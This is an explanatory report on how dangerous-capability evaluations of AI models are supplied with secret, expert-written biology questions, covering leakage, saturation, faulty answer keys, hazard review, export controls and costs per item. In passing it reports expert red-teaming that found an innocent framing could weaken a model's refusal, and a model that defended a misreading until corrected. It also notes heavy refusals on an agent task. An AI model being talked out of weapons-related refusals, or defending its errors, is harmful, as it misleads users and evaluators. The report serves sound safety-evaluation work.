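# Keeping Dangerous-Capability Tests Supplied with Secure, Expert-Written Questions

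## What are held-out expert questions, and why do they run out?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers run these tests on new models before release, and outside evaluators run others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes these evaluations as a key component of AI companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

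Many of the tests consist of written questions. Specialists write them from working experience, because the knowledge being tested often can't be found in textbooks or through a web search. An item is one question or task, together with the answer key or scoring rubric used to judge whether a response is correct. A held-out item is one that its owner keeps out of public view and out of training data. Owners do this because language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, and a model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out.

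### What the result decides

A developer uses the result to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was such a model, but it used the protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

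OpenAI grades its models against two thresholds, High and Critical. It reported that its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, met the High threshold but not the Critical one in biology and chemistry, and the company's Safety Advisory Group approved a matching safeguards plan. Reflection AI, which publishes its model's weights so that anyone can run it, considers whether a release adds risk beyond what similar open models already pose. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the release does not, and rates the model's effect on biological-weapons risk as Limited. Mistakes about open-weight releases are hard to undo because a company cannot recall weights that others have copied.

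For a decision like Anthropic's, a low score is the most useful result a test can give. Ho and Berg argue that a model's poor performance is a good sign that it adds little risk, while good performance is highly ambiguous, because a person with a capable model still needs a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes a similar case for tests as "rule-out evidence", but adds that a poor score is reassuring only if the evaluators have used suitable prompts and tools to draw out the model's full ability. A question is therefore useful only while a model that lacks the dangerous ability would still get it wrong.

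### The parts of an item

Here is an invented, harmless item in a format that several biology tests use.

*A student makes ten solutions of blue food dye, each stronger than the last, and measures how much light each one absorbs. All ten are clear, and each looks darker than the one before. The readings rise in a straight line and then level off for the three strongest. Which of these statements are correct?*

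- *A. Diluting the three strongest solutions, and multiplying the new readings by the dilution factor, will give usable values.*
- *B. The readings level off because the extra dye has not dissolved.*
- *C. So little light passes through the strongest solutions that stray light inside the instrument can account for the levelling.*
- *D. A container with a longer light path will straighten the top of the curve.*

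The answer key is A and C. Under the rule that Reflection AI applied to three such tests, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With Sᵢ for the correct set of statements on item i and Ŝᵢ for the set the model chose, accuracy over N items is

(1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where the bracket counts as one when the two sets match and zero otherwise. The rule makes guessing nearly worthless. Four statements allow fifteen possible selections, so a random pick succeeds about 7% of the time, and with ten statements the figure drops to about 0.1%. It also makes the key fragile: one wrongly classified statement spoils the whole item.

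The same question could be asked without the statements, so that the model answers in its own words. The response would then be graded with a rubric instead of a key. To pass, a response might have to mention that too little light reaches the detector and recommend dilution, and it might fail if it recommends a longer light path.

Two numbers describe how an item behaves. Difficulty is how much ability a test taker needs to have an even chance of getting it right. Discrimination is how sharply the item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. Suppose 80 of 100 laboratory technicians answer the dye question correctly and 30 of 100 first-year students do. The gap of 50 points makes it a good item for telling the groups apart. If 78 of the students succeeded, it would be nearly useless for that purpose, however sound its chemistry. Item response theory, the statistical framework behind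 many large exams, writes the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

with θ for the test taker's ability, b for the item's difficulty and a for its discrimination.

### Written questions among the other kinds of evidence

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes and runs many of these tests, ranks evidence on biological risk by how convincing it is. Arguments from first principles rank lowest. All computer-based tests of a model come next, including written questions, agent tasks and long interviews by experts. Trials with human participants in real laboratories rank higher still, and only an incident or near-miss would outrank those.

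An agent task gives the model tools and a job to finish. One task in SecureBio's ABC-Bench is to write working code for a laboratory robot. Such tasks are closer to real work than written questions are, but models refuse them more often. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model refused almost none of the written questions, but it refused so much of a protein-design workflow that the testers could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

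Expert interviews reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a test question for. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the same model. They found that an innocent framing could sometimes weaken a refusal, and that the model misread a paper and defended the misreading until someone pointed out the error. But such interviews are hard to repeat identically on the next model, and they produce no score to compare across models.

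Human trials, often called uplift studies, measure whether people do better at a task with a model's help than without it. SecureBio estimates that a trial with enough participants to reliably detect a difference costs millions of dollars, while developing a set of questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands. It expects researchers to repeat such trials perhaps once a year. Small trials are cheaper but much less informative. In one, Reflection AI gave 20 people without science degrees five hours to plan a dangerous virology procedure on paper, half with Beam and half with a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

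Written questions are therefore the tests that evaluators can run on every new model and compare across years and companies. Their weakness is validity. Ho and Berg doubt that question sets capture the complications of real laboratory work. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), writing as the heads of SecureBio and of its AI group, call the step from scores to real-world risk an open question. These doubts apply mostly to high scores, because a model that cannot troubleshoot a procedure on paper is unlikely to coach a novice through it at the bench.

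### The GPT-5.5 assessment

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off, and ran four question sets on the later of two versions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical troubleshooting, often from a photograph or micrograph. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions to it, of which 322 passed review. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers everyday laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers work on viruses that a panel judged especially open to misuse, follow the same design. World Class Biology requires free-form answers that draw on knowledge only a few specialists have.

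SecureBio reports the sizes of the first and last sets in the table. The other two sizes come from Reflection AI, which ran all four tests on Beam later in the year. Its count for the pathogen test refers to a July 2026 release. Reflection AI also relays SecureBio's expert reference scores for every set except the virology test, where the figure is SecureBio's own average.

| Question set | Items | Pre-release GPT-5.5 | Refused | Specialists |
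|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 52.0% | none | average 22.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 56.2% | none | median below 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 64.7% | 0.1% | median below 31% |
| World Class Biology | 96 | 53.2% | 4.9% | mean below 14% |

The model outscored every specialist on every set, except one who had answered only two World Class Biology questions. Specialists often answered only some of the questions, and on the virology test SecureBio matched these to each person's declared expertise. The matching favours the specialists, while the small number of questions makes any one person's score noisy. The specialists' averages are so far below the model's that neither effect changes the comparison much.

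Newer models have scored higher. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59% in the later comparison, against 53.2% for the April version, so a change of version or settings can apparently move a score by several points. All 13 publicly downloadable models that Reflection AI tested on the pathogen set, including Beam, also beat the expert reference, with scores from 48.3% to 61%.

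### How an item stops being useful

Leakage is the most familiar cause. If a question and its answer get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory, which is a form of contamination. Keeping questions private makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people need access to a test to use it. The virology test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, a notice from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that supported the test's development. SecureBio keeps the other three sets private but licenses tests to several AI companies. Reflection AI graded World Class Biology answers against the experts' own rubrics, so at least one developer has had access to those rubrics. To check for leakage, SecureBio keeps reserve sets of questions that it shares with no outside party,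 and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest.

An item can also be faulty from the start if its answer key is wrong or its wording allows a second defensible answer. SecureBio noticed a few virology items on which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the experts' key. If a model's answer is right in such a case, it is still marked wrong.

Leaked items usually raise a score and wrong answer keys usually lower it, by amounts that depend on the model's ability. Let p be the share of items that a model can answer by its own ability. If a fraction L of the items has leaked and the model recalls all of those, its score rises to p + L(1 − p). If instead a fraction f of the keys is wrong and the model gets no credit on those items, its score falls to p(1 − f). When L and f are both 10%, a weak model with p at 20% scores 28% on the leaked test and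 18% on the one with wrong keys, while a strong model with p at 90% scores 91% and 81%. As models improve, the error from leaks shrinks and the error from wrong keys grows, so wrong keys become the larger distortion.

Inflated and depressed scores lead to different mistakes in safety decisions. An inflated score can trigger safeguards that a model does not need, and the model then refuses legitimate questions from biologists. It can also discredit the test, since a developer who knows that some items have leaked can attribute any alarming result to memorisation. A depressed score makes a capable model look safe, and SecureBio regards this error, the false negative, as much worse where the harm could be catastrophic. However, a faulty answer key can inflate a score if the model shares the question writer's mistake. Leakage can also produce false reassurance under a comparative rule like Reflection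 AI's. If the older models in the comparison have memorised some items, the baseline is too high and a new model's advance looks smaller than it is.

Even sound, secret items become less useful as models improve. An item provides the most information when the test taker has an even chance of getting it right. In the formula above, that information is a²P(1 − P), which at a 98% chance of success is about a thirteenth of its value at 50%. A test is saturated when the best models score near the maximum and can't be told apart, and its items are then usually retired, meaning permanently removed. Ho and Berg found that most of the publicly described biology tests were saturated by June 2025, with the virology test an exception. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory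 to such tests and concluded that many tasks no longer provide information, though a harder group still separates models.

SecureBio's four sets have not hit the ceiling in that sense, with top scores between about 50% and 70%. The gap between those scores and 100% is hard to interpret because some of the missed questions are too hard for the models and others may have wrong answer keys. On the pathogen test, the five best open models scored within one percentage point of each other, which is a single question on a 100-question test.

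Only someone who knows more than the model can tell a hard question from a faulty one, and such people are becoming scarce. Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, expects that once models outperform the best scientists, those scientists will no longer be able to supply the correct answers that the tests depend on. He proposes asking models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, then running the experiments to get the correct answers. He concedes that this will not work for new ideas, judgements or theories, whose value may take years to become clear.

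## How is a question commissioned from an expert, and what does a finished one cost?

A specialist has to write every replacement question, and the specialist's time makes up most of its price. The evaluator also has to decide what the test should cover, find the writer, decide what is too dangerous to write down, review the draft, try it on current models and human experts, and store it securely. Many drafts fail at one of these steps, so the price of a finished question includes the cost of the failed drafts.

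### Planning, recruiting and drafting

Work usually begins with a content plan, which lists the knowledge the questions should cover. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its developers started from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of what an attacker would have to do. For cybersecurity, the steps were gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The writers then produced questions that an attacker might face at each step, with extra weight on building the tool because that is often the hardest part. Without such a plan, a test tends to cover whatever its writers happen to know and can miss the steps that stop most attackers.

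The next step is to recruit experts. SecureBio asks its writers for at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research, according to its FAQ for contributors. It finds some of them through referrals, paying a specialist $200 for recommending a colleague who supplies at least five questions that make it into the final set, or no more than $40 a question. New writers submit a trial set, and SecureBio invites them to do more if the set is good enough. Some specialists can't accept payment because their employers restrict outside work. Recruiting adds to the cost of each question because each person writes so few. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* counts 57 virologists behind the Virology Capabilities Test, which would mean about nine drafts each, while SecureBio's count of 68 contributors would mean about seven.

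Evaluators can recruit openly for a test on harmless subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 public questions across more than a hundred academic subjects, with nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions. Prizes and the promise of co-authorship attracted them. An evaluator of weapons-related knowledge needs to know much more about each writer, and commercial platforms don't always guarantee that. One advertisement on OpenTrain AI, a freelance marketplace, offered question-writing work under the employer's own account on another company's platform. That company would then have had no reliable record of who wrote each question.

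SecureBio wants questions whose answers a trained biologist from a different field could not find even with a fairly serious literature search. It forbids writers to use language models while drafting, partly because text typed into a chatbot may end up as training data. The best raw material is often unpublished knowledge. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built 71 research-level physics challenges partly from failed trials, tedious intermediate calculations and small insights that rarely appear in papers. Physics results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess, so the writers picked quantities with less predictable values, such as a decimal number to several places.

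For CritPt, coordinators spent at least an hour introducing each writer to language models and the rules for a good question. The writer then submitted a problem with a worked solution, which was often more detailed than a journal paper. Writer and coordinators usually revised it together at least three times, and up to ten times for the most complex problems. Other physicists reviewed the problem and checked the algebra, and a science editor polished the wording. The whole process took more than 40 hours of expert effort per challenge on average. The challenges break down into 190 smaller questions, two to four per challenge, so each smaller question took about 15 hours.

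### When the question itself is dangerous

BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* points out that bad actors could use a benchmark built to measure misuse, however good the builder's intentions. The checked answers are the most hazardous part, because they show a reader which of several plausible methods works. A question bank organised around a threat model would also reveal where attackers tend to get stuck.

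The simplest precaution is to leave the subject out, as Humanity's Last Exam did when it banned content related to weapons of mass destruction. A dangerous-capability test can't do that, so its writers use proxy questions, which test knowledge close to the hazardous kind without stating the hazardous knowledge itself. The WMDP team wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an apprentice locksmith could open its vault, but doesn't want to write down how. It could ask about simpler locks that locksmiths learn first (a precursor), another manufacturer's safe (a neighbour), or one part of the vault's mechanism (a component).

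These proxies differ in how strongly a wrong answer indicates that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A model that doesn't understand a necessary component of a dangerous task can't carry out the task, so failure on a component is good evidence of inability. Failure on a neighbouring topic is weaker evidence, since the model may know the dangerous topic but not the neighbouring one. A question set made up mostly of neighbouring topics could therefore give a low score to a model that has the dangerous knowledge.

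The WMDP team tested whether its proxy questions track hazardous knowledge. Reviewers had removed the most hazardous questions from the public set, and the team kept them privately. The team then used unlearning, which alters a model so that it loses its knowledge of a topic. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that unlearning the public material also removed the model's knowledge on the private questions. This is evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are closely connected inside a model, but it doesn't show that an unaltered model that fails the proxies would also fail the hazardous questions.

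SecureBio's virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI therefore interprets its scores as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Using a safer proxy adds steps to the reasoning from a score to a real danger, a drawback that no budget includes.

Someone still has to decide which draft questions are too sensitive to use. The WMDP team asked its experts to flag sensitive questions and immediately dropped every one they flagged. Two additional experts judged each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. Experts making such judgements have had little to guide them. RAND's Meselson Center published *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* in October 2025 because institutions lacked clear guidance on what hazardous information to disclose.

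### Export controls and classified work

The WMDP team also had outside lawyers check the set against American export law, which can restrict who may write or even read an item. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain the two sets of rules involved. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with military uses, including unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military use. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American evaluator who hands a draft to a British reviewer in the same office may therefore need a licence.

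A licence can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish an evaluation in weeks. Evaluators can sometimes avoid this delay. The civilian rules require no licence to share some biological technology with people from the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperates against chemical and biological weapons. The military rules have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. Both agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years and name the people covered, which would suit an evaluator with a permanent panel of writers much better than one that recruits new people for every set of questions.

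Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, which can cover a published benchmark. Held-out items fit the exemption badly because evaluators look for knowledge that is not in the literature and then keep the items secret, and this can make the items harder to share legally. Bloomfield and colleagues note that proprietary information and confidential test results generally don't qualify. An evaluator can avoid the problem by working only with Americans, but many of the leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

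Classification is a stricter measure, and BlueDot Impact suggests that some work in this field may need it, with suitable institutional backing. Writers could then ask about the hazardous step directly instead of using a proxy. But every writer and reviewer would need a security clearance, and the model would have to run on approved computers. This is probably practical for a small set of questions that a government agency uses to check results from the proxy questions, but much less practical for the hundreds that companies run on every new model.

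### Screening, human baselines and storage

The evaluator tests a draft on current models after reviewers accept it, or sometimes before they see it. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to test their questions on models before submitting them, and the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went through two rounds of human review. The organisers put 2,500 questions in the public set and kept a separate held-out set private.

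Screening saves reviewers from spending time on easy questions, but it distorts the first results. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that scores on their exam were low partly because they had filtered out questions the models could answer. This is a minor problem for an academic benchmark but a serious one for a safety test, where a low score is supposed to be reassuring. If an evaluator removes every question that today's model answers correctly, that model's failure on the rest is almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous. Evaluators can make the test fair by using the screened set to judge later models, or by keeping some questions that current models can answer. Zhu and colleagues avoided selecting problems based on one particular model's failures.

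The evaluator also needs a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who attempt the same items. Without one, the evaluator can't tell whether a model's score of 50% is typical of a student or better than any specialist's. Baselines can also show that an item needs specialist knowledge. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Its experts tried one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists. Burnham calls it an expensive, high-effort set and says it stayed useful for about two years.

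People who take these tests expect to be paid. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that test takers for LitQA2, a set of 248 questions about research papers, received $3 to $6 a question and sometimes $150 more for finishing. On average they earned $50 to $100 an hour. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered mathematicians $150 for four and a half hours, or about $33 an hour, plus a chance at a $10,000 prize pool. Testing groups of experts costs more. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how well experts working together do on the virology test. If that study covered all 322 questions, it cost about $115 a question.

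Finished questions need secure storage. SecureBio removes writers' names, divides the information among its own staff and keeps the data away from AI developers while it builds the test. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, writers signed a nondisclosure agreement and could communicate only through the encrypted messaging app Signal. The organisers worried that a language model might scan ordinary email, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

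### A formula for the cost

The cost of one finished item is

C = (W + R) / s + B + O,

where W is the cost of writing a draft, R the cost of reviewing it, s the survival rate (the share of drafts that pass every check and enter the bank), B the cost of the human baseline for the item, and O its share of overhead such as management, software, lawyers and storage.

Suppose a draft takes ten hours of expert time, including review, at $100 an hour, for a total of $1,000. If half the drafts survive, each finished question requires two drafts on average, which cost $2,000. Three baseline attempts of half an hour each, at the same rate, add $150, bringing the total to $2,150 before overhead.

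The survival rate affects the cost of a finished question more than anything except the hours. A question costs $1,400 if 80% of drafts survive and $4,150 if only a quarter do. The virology test kept 322 of more than 500 questions, or at most 64%, which would bring the cost down to about $1,700. Humanity's Last Exam had a far lower survival rate. Fewer than a fifth of the questions that reached its reviewers appear in the public set, although some others went into the private one.

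The formula assumes that every draft gets a full review. Evaluators can save money by screening first and reviewing only the drafts that pass. Let s₁ be the share of drafts that defeat current models and s₂ the share of those that reviewers accept. The cost becomes

C = W / (s₁ × s₂) + R / s₂ + B + O.

If a draft takes eight hours to write and two to review, with s₁ at 62.5% and s₂ at 80%, half the drafts survive, as before. Each finished item then costs $1,600 for writing and $250 for review, or $2,000 in total with the baseline. If a stronger model comes out and only 20% of drafts are too hard for it, writing rises to $5,000 and the total to $5,400, though wages and hours per draft have not changed. Better models make replacement items more expensive as well as making the old ones too easy.

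In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians together for a weekend to write FrontierMath problems that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Ken Ono, one of the meeting's leaders, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level open problem in number theory, and it solved the problem in about ten minutes. The group eventually found ten problems that the model could not solve. Thirty people working for two days comes to six person-days per problem, about the same effort as a CritPt challenge. The true figure could be higher, because some of the mathematicians may have arrived with ideas they had already worked on.

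### Who pays for the failed drafts

Evaluators do not always pay for questions that fail. The LitQA2 team first paid writers $50 an hour, then switched to a fee for each accepted question, set so that writers still earned at least $50 an hour. Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem in its hardest tier that o4-mini failed to solve. At six eight-hour days per problem, that averages about $156 an hour, but a writer would earn nothing for problems the model solved.

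Humanity's Last Exam shifted even more of the cost onto contributors. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced a $500,000 prize fund that September. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, while writers of the other accepted questions were offered only co-authorship. The fund comes to about $7 for each of the 70,000 logged attempts. Contributors effectively donated most of the labour, which few evaluators could count on for a secret test whose questions the writers can never show to anyone. SecureBio does offer acknowledgement in its paper, and co-authorship to people who contribute more extensively.

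### What experts charge

An hourly rate of $100 is realistic for this field. The closest match is Weekday AI's *Biosecurity Research Specialist (PhD)* (May 2026), a job posting that offers $105 an hour to scientists who can interpret pathogen biology and evaluate laboratory protocols. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, pays less for general science. Its *Biology Expert* listing offers $60 to $80 an hour for writing biology problems in the style of the international olympiad, and its *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts* listing offers $55 to $80 an hour for difficult problems in other fields.

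Average pay depends heavily on which jobs are counted. Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), with postings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the national average for AI trainers at about $31, because that occupation includes simple data labelling. Advertised maximums are even less reliable. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, has a recruitment page, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, that offers physicists up to $50 an hour or up to $318 for a problem with its solution. Another version of the page offers up to $118 an hour.

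Much of this expert work produces training data rather than tests. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert-level questions, which took about two hours each. Each answer therefore cost about $200, not including the cost of writing the question. Evaluators have to compete for specialists with the companies whose models they test. The training may also shorten the useful life of test items, since teaching a model to handle one kind of problem may make items on similar problems too easy.

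An evaluator who hires through an intermediary pays more than the writer receives. The research firm Sacra estimates that 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to its contractors. At those proportions, the buyer pays $143 to $167 for every $100 the expert receives. The $2,150 item in the example would cost about $3,100 to $3,600 if all the labour were hired this way.

### Published costs per item

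Most published figures cover only part of the formula, so they are hard to compare directly. Educational testing has the longest record. *Some Useful Cost-Benefit Criteria for Evaluating Computer-based Test Delivery Models and Systems* (Luecht, 2005) gives a typical range for computer-based exams. *Implementing Computer Adaptive Testing to Improve Achievement Opportunities* (Birdsall, 2011), a report for the English exams regulator Ofqual, cites figures that Lawrence Rudner published in 2007 for the GMAT, the admissions test for business schools. The table lists them alongside the AI figures.

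| Test | Year | Cost or payment per item | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 2024 | about $48 | stated development budget of "over $200K", divided by 4,157 items |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2024 | $5,000, $500 or nothing | prizes only |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 2025 | $7,500 | payment to the writer |
| CritPt | 2025 | about $4,000 | 40 hours of expert effort, valued here at $100 an hour |
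| Computer-based exams (Luecht) | 2005 | several hundred to over $1,500 | writing, editing, trial and publication |
| GMAT (Birdsall) | 2007 | $1,500 to $2,500 | development |

At $100 an hour, WMDP's average of $48 a question would buy less than half an hour of an expert's time, yet at least two experts from different organisations checked every question after it was written. Contributors must have worked very quickly, accepted low pay or donated some of their time. The average rises only to about $55 if the budget is divided by the 3,668 questions in the version that Inspect Evals' *WMDP* now distributes. The format also kept costs down, since each item is a four-choice question and many cover knowledge available online.

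The 2024 figures are out of date. When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it, and a writer could defeat the leading models with a fact from a narrow specialty. An evaluator who budgeted $50 a question today would probably get questions that current models answer easily. CritPt and the hardest tier of FrontierMath are better guides to what a hard question costs now, although they test physics and mathematics, where a long calculation can make a problem harder. Hard biology questions depend more on laboratory experience, and a virologist may be able to write one in much less than 40 hours.

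The exam figures are close to the worked example, even though almost any GMAT question requires far less specialised knowledge than a virology question. Exam developers spend much of the money on process. Luecht's average includes payments to writers, editors and publication specialists, and the cost of administering and analysing trials. It excludes items that simulate a practical task, which can cost thousands of dollars each. Both exam figures are about two decades old, so the same work would cost more now.

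Exam developers have two advantages over AI evaluators. They can get trial data almost free by adding unscored items to a live test, and more than 200,000 people a year were taking the GMAT when Rudner wrote. An evaluator has to find and pay every expert who attempts an item. GMAT items can also last a very long time, which spreads the development cost over many sittings. Luecht therefore counts an item's working life as part of its cost, so a subject whose items leak or go out of date quickly is more expensive, even if each item costs the same to write.

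The worked example's figure of $2,150 an item is roughly in line with SecureBio's estimate that a set of questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop. At that rate, the pathogen test's 100 items would cost $215,000 and the virology test's 322 items about $690,000. The lower end of SecureBio's range would mean less than $1,000 an item for a 100-item set, which is possible if writers need only a few hours per item and most drafts are kept.

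### What secrecy and hazard add

A security-sensitive item costs extra at almost every step. If two more experts each spend half an hour judging whether a draft is too dangerous, as in the WMDP procedure for biology and chemistry, that adds $100 per draft, or $200 per finished item. The price in the worked example then rises from $2,150 to $2,350. If the experts also reject a fifth of the drafts that would otherwise have survived, the survival rate falls from 50% to 40% and the price rises to $2,900, so the rejections add more to the price than the reviewers' fees do.

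Other costs hardly depend on the number of items. As an invented example, export-control advice, secure computers and checks on staff might come to $30,000 for a set. That would add $300 an item to a set of 100, but only about $93 an item to a set of 322, so secrecy adds more to the cost of each item in a small set. A month's wait for a licence can also mean that a new model is released before anyone has tested it on the new items. Spending more does not always prevent delays. Burnham personally reviews every problem in one of Epoch AI's mathematics sets, and says that this limits how fast the set can grow.

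Public sources do not give the figures needed to work out what a hazardous question costs. SecureBio tells prospective writers that it pays by the question, but its FAQ does not give the amount. The WMDP team published a single total without separating the cost of hazard review or legal advice. Nobody appears to have published the cost of questions written in classified settings, or the share of otherwise sound drafts that reviewers reject as too dangerous. That share may be the most important missing number, because reviewers are most likely to reject the drafts closest to a real weapon, and those drafts are also likely to come from the specialists who are hardest to find.

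## How often are expert-written questions wrong, and how are faults caught?

Many items that pass every check and enter an item bank still have faults. Auditors who rechecked well-known tests in 2025 and 2026 found faults in about 15% to more than 40% of the items, and in a much larger share of the items that strong models miss. These tests cover mathematics, science, medicine and programming, not dangerous capabilities, so the figures are only a guide to how common faults might be in SecureBio's private sets.

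Some faults are easy to see. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reproduces a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, about which of four events is a biotic factor (a living part of the environment) that could affect how fast a population grows. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is a sudden fall in the animals' food supply. Faults in harder tests are often less visible, such as a missing assumption or a second answer that a specialist could defend.

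### What the audits found

Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity before Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The second version, released that June after human reviewers followed up, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports higher scores across the board.

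A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead of solving the problem from scratch can easily overlook a missing condition. By 2026, models could attempt every problem many times. These repeated attempts probably explain much of the jump from 5% to 42%, although the later review may also have counted smaller faults.

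Expert reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set.

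The exam's organisers replied with lower figures. In two audits of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count, so the counting rule explains much of the gap with FutureHouse's figure. FutureHouse also counted answers that published papers contradicted, while the organisers counted answers that experts disputed, and either method can flag a correct answer.

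The exam required that current models fail a question, which probably raised the share of faulty questions, because models fail nearly every question that has a wrong answer key. Suppose that one in 20 of the 70,000 logged attempts involved a wrong key and that the models failed all 3,500 of those. The models failed about 13,000 attempts overall, so questions with wrong keys would have made up 27% of those that went on to human review. Any evaluator who keeps only the drafts that strong models fail will raise the share of faulty ones in the same way.

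In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 public questions of the exam. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original statement or answer was wrong. The ratio of these gains suggests that roughly a quarter of the items had a fault serious enough to change scores. Many of the other repairs may have changed only the notation or the worked solution.

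In programming, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real software bug and pass hidden tests. OpenAI had built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and a further team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty despite the earlier reviews. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the newer test's 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

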